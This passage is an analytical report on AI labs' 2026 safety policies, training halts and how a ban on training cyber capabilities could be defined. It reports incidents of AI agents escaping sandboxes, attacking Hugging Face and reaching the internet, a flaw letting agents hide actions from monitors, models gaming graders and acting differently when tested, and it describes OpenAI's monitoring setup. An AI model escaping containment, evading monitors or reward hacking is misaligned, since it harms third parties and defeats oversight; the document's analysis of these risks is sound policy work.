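In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic admitted that part of its original plan had failed. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But the test results were too ambiguous to make a strong case to outsiders, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The safeguards for the higher levels also looked very hard, perhaps impossible, for one company to achieve. Anthropic could have defined those levels so that compliance was easy, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

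Williams and Freund also report a less flattering justification. Crossing a higher threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. This is a serious problem for any training rule that relies on the developer's own tests. The more a positive result would hurt the developer, the stronger the temptation to find a negative one, and a training ban would increase that harm.

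Drawing mainly on Williams and Freund's comparison, the changes were roughly these:

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards lag behind capabilities | Pause, unless a rival's conduct justified lower safeguards | No general promise to pause, but delays in two situations defined by competitors |
| ASL-3 protections | Promised | Still promised, whatever rivals do |
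| Security against theft by states | Promised for more capable models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Written case for safety when a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | Promised | A "strong argument" recommended for the industry, at a higher threshold |
| A rival has a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | No equivalent promise | A significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

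According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could weaken them if rivals lagged. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

The gap between what Anthropic promises and what it recommends is widest for models that could automate AI research. It promises ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its critical development work and systematic checks on its models' behaviour. It recommends that every developer of such a model make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use the model, or its stolen weights, to make catastrophe significantly more likely.

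The two surviving commitments to delay, in an appendix on competitors, do not cover a close race in which at least one serious rival is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for. Both also require clear or strong evidence about other companies, and Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to know which scenario applies. A secretive competitor could therefore prevent either commitment from taking effect by revealing nothing.

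If Anthropic goes ahead partly because other companies' models pose similar risks, and it judges the industry-wide risk to be high, its Risk Report must describe the comparison, how it affected the decision, and what Anthropic did to alert the public and encourage regulation. For this situation, the company has largely replaced its duty to stop with a requirement to explain why it continued.

### Whether a lone halt would achieve nothing

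Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop training. Anthropic would probably fall behind if it stopped, but it's much less clear that stopping wouldn't make the world safer.

Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and could have prompted efforts to solve the collective action problem itself. They doubt that a Risk Report would have the same effect if Anthropic used it to call the risk unacceptable and then justify deployment. But a pause would prompt action only if others were receptive, and Anthropic's account of federal politics suggests that it didn't expect them to be. No leading developer has tested this by carrying out a long, costly pause alone as a warning to the others.

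Kaplan's case also assumes that others are moving ahead and that Anthropic adds nothing to the danger. Mowshowitz objects that by spring 2026 Anthropic's models were clearly at the frontier, and that the new policy allows the company to reach a dangerous threshold before anyone else. The old exception applied only when a rival had crossed the threshold or was about to. A company in the lead can hardly argue that others have already created the danger. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead answers part of this objection, but the promise ends once Anthropic believes it no longer has a significant lead.

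The argument also assumes that rivals' behaviour is fixed, although Anthropic's first policy helped to change it. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. If other companies copied its commitments, they may also copy its decision to drop them. Williams and Freund worry about this, especially that others will weaken their promises without adopting the new reports.

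Even if Anthropic is right about halts, its argument is weaker against a training ban. A developer that halts gives up progress in everything from coding to translation, while one that declined to train for one narrow biological capability would keep most of its lead, if it could separate that capability from the rest. Release safeguards also put a developer at a disadvantage, since some customers will prefer a rival with fewer refusals. Anthropic has kept its ASL-3 protections regardless of what rivals do, presumably because it can withstand that disadvantage.

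### OpenAI's clause and the employees' letter

The same concern motivated the clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that lets the company lower its requirements after a rival's careless release. OpenAI adopted the clause in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped its pledge.

OpenAI's trigger is narrower than Anthropic's old exception in one respect. Anthropic could have acted when a rival was about to cross a threshold, perhaps in an unreleased model, while OpenAI has to wait for an actual release, which outsiders can also observe. But OpenAI's clause covers Critical systems, so as written it could be used to loosen the requirement to halt development as well as the conditions on release. A careless release by one company could then lead to more permissive training at another.

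In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from employees, called for coordination on the basis of this premise. If a halt by one developer fails because its competitors carry on, the remedy is for the competitors to slow down too. The premise is therefore not an argument against a rule that binds all developers.

Anthropic accepts much of this in its policy. It writes that the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all relevant frontier developers and decide whose safety arguments are good enough. If governments do this through national laws, Anthropic wants them to harmonise their standards to avoid a race to the bottom. Williams and Freund reply that the company should then push harder for strong regulation. They acknowledge the political environment is difficult, but think Anthropic is doing less than its own reasoning implies it should.

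### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics rely more on how Anthropic's staff described the old policy than on its text. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. In one public exchange, a commenter complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, replied that the conditions were very clear, quoted the pledge and called such criticism lazy. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, adds that the whole point of a commitment is that others can rely on it when conditions are unfavourable.

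Some of the same critics think the company was right to drop the pledge. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and agrees with abandoning it, but he thinks a company should still be held accountable for breaking a promise, even a foolish one.

The promise was never strictly unconditional, because it had an exception for rivals and Anthropic always kept the power to amend the policy. But the exception does little to defend the company. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not arisen, so it rewrote the rule before any rival had forced it to. Williams and Freund, who largely accept Anthropic's reasons, find that the company gave people the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

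Kaplan denies that the company made a U-turn. Hubinger says he was defending the clarity of the lines and never claimed they would not move. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic employee, says the company misjudged how favourable conditions for policy and coordination would be by now. He also says the new commitments still carry some weight because they let outsiders verify more.

Drake Thomas, also at Anthropic, concedes the most. He writes that the company and many of its staff, including him, showed poor judgement in presenting the early commitments as far more ironclad than they should have. He still considers version 3.0 an improvement. He thinks precise thresholds backed by a threat to halt led to bad priorities and did little to reduce risk. He also points out that the early versions never defined "commitment".

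Williams and Freund compare three options Anthropic had. It could keep the pledge and pause, and so fall behind. It could keep the pledge and use the exception, but then it would be tempted to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the pledge openly and offer more transparency. They prefer the third option, partly because they already thought a pause was unlikely. They were rather negative about the change at first, and changed their minds mainly because of the Risk Reports and the published safety goals. They are still concerned that Anthropic will largely be assessing its own work.

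Mowshowitz agrees that admitting the change early is better than breaking the pledge quietly before a release. He suggests Anthropic should now say it is "intending" to do things rather than "committed" to them. The distinction would also matter for a voluntary training ban, because a company could repeal the ban by the same procedure.

### Stated reasons and commercial incentives

Anthropic's stated reasons concern the public interest, namely total risk, safety research and the influence of careful developers. Critics suspect that money and status matter more. Habryka points out that the employees who defended the old policy gained social approval for working at Anthropic, and claims they are now each worth at least tens of millions of dollars. Rob Bensinger, another critic, thinks people at AI companies tend to justify harmful behaviour on thin utilitarian grounds and fixate on power and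 status.

There is good evidence that the incentive exists. Anthropic says in its policy that safety work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Kaplan argued for continuing partly on the grounds that the company would otherwise lose relevance as an innovator. Williams and Freund explain that the old thresholds also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid unwelcome findings.

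There is some evidence that Anthropic benefited from the pledge while it lasted. Ó hÉigeartaigh alleges that the company used it to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to regulate. Thomas accepts that the policy played some part in recruitment, though he thinks talk of not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities mattered more. He disputes the claim about regulation because he saw the voluntary commitments as a way to show that such rules could work, which would make them easier to put into law. Ó hÉigeartaigh says he cannot confirm the suggestion that the pledge also helped attract investors. Thomas declined to discuss internal fundraising, noting only that Anthropic's first major funding round came well before the policy existed.

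According to Thomas, staff could see early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025. Anthropic then published two more versions of the old policy, in March and May, and kept the pledge in place until February 2026. This suggests that the change wasn't a sudden reaction to one commercial opportunity, but it also means that outsiders relied on a promise that people inside the company were already reconsidering.

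None of this shows that commercial pressure decided the matter. A company would keep training if it sincerely believed that halting alone would be useless, but also if it only wanted revenue. The two motives should lead to different behaviour when caution would hurt the company. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic some credit for standing by its position in a confrontation with the US Department of War, although he expects it to keep releasing models in almost any circumstances. He has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for a long time even though doing so hurts it significantly.

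## Harm before release, and the training halts of 2026

In the second half of 2026, after Anthropic had dropped its general pledge to pause, OpenAI twice halted some of its training and Anthropic postponed its next large training run. Both companies were largely trying to prevent harm that a model can cause before release. Someone can steal the weights, employees can run into trouble when using the model internally, or the model itself can take harmful actions during training or testing.

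### Theft, internal use and the model's own actions

Theft becomes possible as soon as a company saves a copy of the weights, which it does throughout training. A rule about release can make good security a condition of selling the model, but it doesn't protect the copies saved in the months before. Thieves may also want the training methods, which would help a rival build its own model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic plans to move more of its research into highly restricted computing clusters, partly for this reason. The company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That total doesn't show how many could have given an intruder access to the weights, but it's a good reason not to assume that an unreleased model is secure.

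The harm a model can do in internal use depends largely on what employees connect it to. OpenAI's staff can give a model access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that a few employees used internally. Its persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and it failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. A developer can require a safety review before internal use, as it would before release, but such a review relies on tests, and OpenAI's tests had missed these failures.

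A rule about release does not cover the model's actions during training or testing. In reinforcement learning, a model may run code and use tools many thousands of times before anyone has measured what the finished version can do. Any of those actions could affect an outside system if the model's confinement fails.

Harm before release has already happened. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and launched an autonomous cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was evaluating the agents' cyber skills at the time and had not yet applied the same protections to its tests as to its products.

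OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes from later testing that the safeguards on the company's commercial products would have prevented the attack. If that is right, OpenAI had adequate safeguards but was using them in the wrong place, roughly as one would expect under a framework that attaches most of its conditions to release. The company has since reviewed its models' activity more broadly and informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Many of those incidents may have been minor, but there are too many to treat the Hugging Face incident as a one-off.

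### OpenAI's halts from July to October

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored restricted code execution, then reviewed the remaining workloads one at a time to decide which could resume.

On 6 August, after testing Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the attack, OpenAI separately concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI announced the finding the next day. It paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security controls, strengthened protection of the model's weights, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra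 model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place. A few days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns, and noted that OpenAI still planned to release it.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed its two-week halt of reinforcement learning, which included some of Astra's training. Its largest planned run, for future versions of Astra, stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI kept some smaller experimental runs on hold after that.

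OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, so it's hard to tell how much the capability thresholds in its framework contributed to the halt. The framework required stronger safeguards for a Critical model, but OpenAI might well have stopped after the attack even if Astra had tested as harmless.

The monitoring that OpenAI expanded during the halt starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text, that the model generates. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing a concern. If the alert involves a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is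 false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. Up to an hour could therefore pass before anyone intervenes, and the software can take many actions a minute. By November, OpenAI had also built a system that, once instructed, can stop a research workload's further outputs within 35 seconds, IT之家 reported.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers, meaning the work of running a model rather than adjusting its weights. This is a lot of extra compute in reinforcement learning, where models generate enormous numbers of attempts, but the 20% applies only to the monitored inference, not to OpenAI's whole computing budget.

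By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold. In assessments led by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the same announcement, 25 days after first warning that the model might be Critical, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The company would initially limit advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, and it had trained the model to refuse more reliably. On its cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development, but the model it then prepared to release still had the dangerous capability in its weights.

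The second halt began on 20 September, when a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, then had teams of agents look for other ways to escape. The agents escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments in which models run code, and reached the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses the agents had found and resumed training on 1 October. In November, OpenAI wrote that it considers training without live internet access the responsible approach for frontier models.

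The second incident reflects badly on the first halt, which OpenAI had made in the summer partly to harden its research environments. A model got past the network restrictions 23 days after the largest run restarted. In the company's defence, it says it contained the incident, and its agents found no way to reach the internet that was both trivial to exploit and hidden from the monitors.

On 22 October, three weeks after training had resumed, the outside organisations METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that they had not verified the fixes.

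### What a safety case for training must contain

OpenAI published its proposal for safety cases on 28 September, during the second halt. Safety cases traditionally support a decision to deploy a system, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, but OpenAI would require them during training. This resembles normal engineering practice. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety assurance begins at the start of development and continues until the system goes out of service.

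OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, the way the company makes decisions, and the investigation of incidents. Pieced together from The Indian Express, Mowshowitz's outline and IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a developer would have to do roughly the following:

- Check that training doesn't reward bad conduct. Agents and people review the training tasks, and graders penalise a model that exploits flaws in a task instead of solving it.
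- Measure the model's alignment, including under worst-case stress tests. The developer also tracks whether the model recognises that it is in a test, and sets thresholds that would block the run.
- Attack the sandboxes and surrounding infrastructure with saved copies of the model from the run itself, after first analysing whether it is safe to do so. This extends to every service the model could touch, such as a stored copy of web pages.
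- Monitor the run live with a system that misses very little, and keep transcripts in a form that nobody can alter later. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
- Give several senior managers a veto each, and invite dissent through pre-mortems, in which staff imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain why. The managers in charge answer for the safety case and the response to any incident in their performance reviews.
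- Describe the risks that remain. After an incident, find the root cause, publish the results, and trace where the company has used the misaligned model to generate data or grade other models.

Tracing those uses matters because rolling back one set of weights may not be enough. Suppose a developer uses a model for a month to score the training of its successor, then discovers that the model has been deceiving its graders. Deleting the first model would not remove its influence on the second.

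These requirements concern how a model behaves and whether the developer can contain it. A developer could meet all of them while rewarding a model for getting better at finding software flaws, as long as it did so in a secure environment with senior approval. The proposal therefore sets stricter conditions for continuing a training run, and a training ban would need a separate rule about what developers may train a model to do.

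Mowshowitz thinks full implementation would put the industry far ahead of where it is now, but still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. He would give vetoes to the board and ordinary technical staff as well as senior managers. He also wants an attempt at misconduct to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model abandons it for strategic reasons. That seems sensible, since a company that counts only successful escapes learns about its model's intentions too late.

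Long makes the more basic argument that it isn't clear how to apply the methods of safety engineering to advanced AI, or whether they work, because applying them immediately raises unsolved scientific problems. Safety engineers start by drawing a boundary between the system and its environment. If the boundary is too narrow, they miss risks the developer is responsible for, and if it is too wide, the developer has to answer for things it cannot control. Engineers also usually assess safety under stated operating conditions and for the intended use. The Hugging Face attack illustrates the difficulty, because the agents left the conditions under which OpenAI meant to run them, and the damage occurred in another company's systems.

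OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be difficult to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November, it wrote that it had introduced them as a process and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine models during training and internal use. Apollo planned to place six people inside the company for four months. Among other things, it will assess whether training gave the models an incentive to subvert their developers. OpenAI may redact confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it may not redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that the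 arrangement falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Even so, outsiders with access to training data and saved copies of the models could check a safety case in ways that readers of a published summary cannot.

### Anthropic's delayed pretraining run

Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Smaller-scale pretraining research continues in the meantime. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) sets out principles for AI legislation and describes steps that Anthropic is taking voluntarily, including this delay. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* adds that Amodei may extend the delay if progress on safety and security doesn't satisfy him.

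Amodei said that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. Anthropic had raised the standards it must meet before training the next generation, and needed time to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. Mathur reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, many from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others. The company is also improving its pretraining data and reinforcement learning tasks. Before it adopts a significant new training method, it assesses whether the method is safe and whether people will still be able to monitor the resulting model.

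Delaying pretraining has an advantage over halting reinforcement learning, because no new model exists yet that someone could steal or misuse, or that could break out of a test. OpenAI already had a capable model when it stopped, so it still had to guard the weights and control their use. Anthropic's delay provides this protection only until pretraining begins, and it doesn't cover the models Anthropic already has.

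Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up about half of it. Mint also reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay holds back about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have the year before, provided that the continuing research doesn't make up the difference.

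The decision is some evidence against the view that Anthropic would never accept a competitive disadvantage after dropping its pledge. It also challenges Jared Kaplan's argument in February that the company wouldn't help anyone by stopping training. Amodei reconciles the two positions by distinguishing between slowing down and stopping. He still thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he is convinced that developers need to slow down enough to proceed safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

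Amodei presents the voluntary steps as evidence that the company believes in its legislative proposals. This is close to the signal Williams and Freund hoped a pause might send. It's too early to say whether it will work.

### Who decides when a halt ends

OpenAI's two halts and Anthropic's delay were all temporary and voluntary. OpenAI resumed once it considered its safeguards good enough, and Anthropic can do the same. None of them put a capability off limits. At the end of the summer, Astra still had the cyber skill that had caused the alarm. OpenAI then used teams of its strongest models to attack its own sandboxes. The models found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and OpenAI disclosed it. This is evidence for the dual-use argument in computer security, because the same kind of skill that made an escape more dangerous also helped to find ways out of the sandboxes.

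OpenAI's best evidence that a halt can work without a ban comes from a test based on the Hugging Face attack. The company gave models very hard tasks and watched whether they tried to break into surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of the tests when it ran without production safeguards, while Astra, although more skilled, never did. This suggests that a model's conduct can improve as its capability increases. But OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, after it knew which failure to look for. A model that recognises a test may also behave better in it than elsewhere, which OpenAI warns developers about in its own guidelines. The problems that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra also show that an improvement in one model may not carry over to the next.

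Critics doubt that a company can be trusted to decide when to resume. The security researcher Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, accuses OpenAI of assuming that its reinforcement learning must go ahead and then trying to minimise the incidents. Heelan thinks that a company should train only if it can guarantee that its models won't interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses, and that any difficulty in giving that guarantee is the company's problem. By this standard, the halts of two weeks and 11 days were too short, since OpenAI resumed without such a guarantee both times. Mowshowitz would tolerate some expected damage if OpenAI could and did pay for it, but not if the damage could be unbounded.

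David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned, objects to the company's habit of fixing problems only after they emerge, which he thinks makes failures practically certain. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he wants AI developers to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation, where layers of redundancy keep a single fault from becoming a disaster. OpenAI's halts fit his description fairly well, since the first followed an attack and the second followed an escape. The early pause of Astra work fits less well, because OpenAI acted on test results before that model had caused any known harm, and Anthropic's delay doesn't fit at all.

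Robinson and Mowshowitz both think that rules alone won't solve this. Mowshowitz argues in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that people determined to game a rule will always find a way, so a company also needs staff who care about its purpose. A safety case is easy to game because the same company writes it, approves it and profits when training resumes. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, opposes Amodei's call to slow down and regards it as a distraction, but he has said that if experiments have become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down". A self-imposed 11-day halt satisfies neither Huang nor the people who want a binding slowdown.

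The developers reply that even these halts were expensive. OpenAI wrote in August of "great cost and delays to frontier research", when many of the Astra workloads were still on hold. In November it conceded that its new requirements slow releases, though it thinks the added confidence justifies this. Outsiders can't easily check how large the losses were. OpenAI still began releasing Astra in early September, so it could evidently withstand a short halt, but this is little evidence of whether a company could survive one lasting a year.

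OpenAI also complains that it had to bear the cost without knowing whether its rivals were taking comparable precautions. It wants common standards so that more careful companies aren't at a disadvantage, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Such standards could also mean that the company losing money during a halt no longer decides when to end it, but OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify how anyone would enforce them.

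## What counts as training a model for a capability

A common standard that banned a capability would need a way to tell when a developer had broken it. Suppose the standard forbids training a model to write exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw in software. A developer trains a model to repair software, and the model also learns to write excellent exploits. Whether the developer has broken the rule depends on whether the rule concerns the developer's purpose, the training data, the behaviour that training rewarded, or the resulting model.

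### Four tests for a breach

- Under a purpose test, a developer breaches the ban if it chose any part of the training in order to give the model the capability or improve it.
- Under a data test, a developer breaches the ban if it trained the model on more than a permitted amount of listed material, whatever its reason.
- Under a reward test, a developer breaches the ban if it scored the model's outputs in such a way that displaying the capability earned a higher score.
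- Under a result test, a developer breaches the ban if the trained model reaches a stated level of performance when testers switch off its safeguards and make a stated effort to bring out its best. How the model came by the ability doesn't matter.

A purpose test covers a company that sets out to build a model for cyberattacks, even if the attempt fails. If the test counts only what developers want, it permits almost all general training. If it also counts what they can reasonably foresee, training any advanced coding model might be a breach, because developers now know that such models tend to become good at attacking software.

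A regulator could apply a data test before training starts. But Bengio and colleagues report that researchers are still unsure how particular features of the data produce new capabilities, so a list of forbidden material may not match the capability it is meant to prevent. They also note that developers can hardly be sure of removing every harmful document from such large datasets. The definition above therefore needs to permit some amount of harmful material, because with a limit of zero, one stray document would put a developer in breach even if the model learned nothing useful from it.

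Under a reward test, training counts as training for a capability if the developer builds and grades exercises in that capability during reinforcement learning. The test has to exclude pretraining, which rewards the model for predicting any text, including exploits. That exclusion exempts training a model to imitate finished exploits, since nobody grades the model's own attempts. The test also misses skills that a model learns from permitted exercises and can apply to forbidden ones.

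Only a result test covers a capability that the developer neither wanted nor trained for directly, but its verdict depends heavily on how the testers work. For example, CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks, measures whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software from a brief description. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 78.8% of them without safeguards and 1.0% with them. The rule must also specify how much retraining the testers may do, because, as Bengio and colleagues report, fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse attempts to make a model unlearn something.

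A result test could set a fixed capability level, but then a company that downloads a model already above that level and trains it only to translate Portuguese would be in breach. The test could instead limit the increase from one model to the next, but then a developer could reach any level in small permitted steps.

### Four hard cases

| Case | Purpose | Data | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
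| A model trained to repair software learns to attack it | No breach, unless foresight counts | Breach if the list includes examples of known flaws | No breach if graders score only the repair | Breach |
| A general model reads virology textbooks | No breach, unless foresight counts | Breach if textbooks are on the list | No breach | Depends on how much the model can do with them |
| A company tunes a version for vetted security defenders | Breach, unless the rule accepts defensive purposes | Probably a breach | Breach if graders score working attacks | Breach if the version reaches the stated level |
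| A small model learns from a larger model's outputs | Depends on why the developer chose the outputs | Breach if the list covers such outputs | No breach if the model only imitates | Depends on how much skill carries over |

The repair case is hard even under a reward test, because confirming a flaw often involves the first steps of an attack. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers find bugs with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model announced in April. The model reads a program's code, runs the program to test suspected flaws, and writes a bug report with an exploit that proves the flaw is real. A company that trained a repair model on this workflow would be rewarding the forbidden skill if it graded the exploit, but would comply if it graded only the patch, although the model might learn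 much the same thing.

Under a result test, two developers could train on the same virology textbooks and get different verdicts, because a more capable model may be able to combine facts that a weaker one can only repeat. The verdict may also be unclear. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 acknowledges that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model crosses the company's threshold for known biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as if it does, but taking the same precaution under a ban would mean finding a developer in breach on evidence that even the developer considers inconclusive.

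When a company offers defenders a special version of a model, it matters whether the company trains that version or only removes restrictions from an existing model. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available to a small number of trusted partners. Testing both with safeguards off would therefore measure the same capability twice. A training ban meant to allow that capability only in the defenders' version would have to require a separately trained model for everyone else.

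Rules that restrict training data by subject can miss capabilities a model learns from another model's outputs. A larger model's answers to coding questions may contain no exploits and still pass on some of its skill at finding flaws. A stricter rule could forbid training on the outputs of any model that has the banned capability, whatever the outputs are about. This would affect a lot of ordinary training, since even Opus 5, a large model, was trained partly on synthetic data from other models.

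### Capabilities that nobody sought

The repair case resembles Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues write that the company did not explicitly train the model to have its cyber capabilities. They attribute these capabilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and add that the same improvements made the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws.

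Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write exploits for flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, and the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits and partly succeeded on 29 more. Engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to look overnight for a flaw that would let an attacker run code on a remote machine, and they had a working exploit by morning.

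The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview separately and also found it more capable than earlier models. The model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to and gave it network access. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

The institute's tests confirm that the capability exists, but outsiders have only Anthropic's account of where it came from. The word "explicitly" also leaves open the possibility that a general coding curriculum included security exercises. I think the account is plausible, because attacking and repairing software require so much of the same knowledge, but a developer defending itself under a purpose test would give the same explanation.

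In *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter*, the commentator uberdavid proposes a more specific explanation, that enough reinforcement learning on coding tasks teaches a model to look for weaknesses in systems generally. The graders and test environments for these tasks are imperfect, and a model can earn a high score by exploiting their flaws instead of doing the task. This is a guess about Anthropic's training. If it were right, Anthropic might have breached a reward test without meaning to, because its graders would in practice have rewarded adversarial skill.

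Anthropic has since given similar accounts of other models, and it has run them all on the same test. Each model receives crashes in an old version of Firefox, sorted into 50 categories. It has five attempts at each category to build an exploit that reads a secret and copies it to another directory. The test leaves out some of the browser's usual defences. The scores below are for models without safeguards.

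| Model | Reported approach to cyber training | Full exploit | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic did not explicitly train for the capability | 70.8% | 86.8% |
| Opus 4.7 | Anthropic experimented with reducing the capability | 1.2% | 35.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic withheld cyber-focused training | 8.8% | 68.8% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic did not deliberately train on cybersecurity tasks | 52.4% | 87.2% |

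The description of Opus 4.8 comes from Quartz (2026). Quartz also reported that Anthropic took the same approach with Opus 5 and that the newer model's cyber performance rose anyway. Anthropic attributes Opus 5's cyber skill to general improvements.

Anthropic explains the cyber skill of Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, in almost the same words. On ExploitBench, where models try to exploit 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Sonnet 5 produced no complete exploits and Opus 5 produced 99. If Anthropic's description is accurate, a purpose test would permit both models, but a result test could easily permit Sonnet 5 and forbid Opus 5.

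In a test by the AI Security Institute, an early version of Opus 5 completed an entire simulated attack on a company network in eight of ten attempts, about as well as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. The institute judged the model capable of attacking small, weakly defended business networks once it had access. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result is weaker evidence of how the model would do against a company with a competent security team.

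Withholding cyber training may still have had some effect. In another of Anthropic's tests, models looked for flaws in open-source programs and tried to exploit them. Opus 5 had at least some success on 79.4% of targets, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, but it took full control of only four programs, while Mythos 5 took control of 13. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic presents the weaker exploit skill as deliberate. It might equally reflect Mythos 5 being the stronger model overall. Models with general coding ability seem to need little extra training to find flaws, but they may need more specialised practice to exploit them. Determining whether the gap comes from withheld training or overall ability would require comparing models that differ only in their cyber training.

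### Deliberately lowering cyber ability

Trying to reduce a model's cyber capabilities is different from leaving out cyber training. Anthropic has reported trying to reduce them once. When it released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, shortly after announcing Mythos Preview, it wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning to lower cyber skill more than other skills. Anthropic did not explain the method in the announcement or report how much difference it made.

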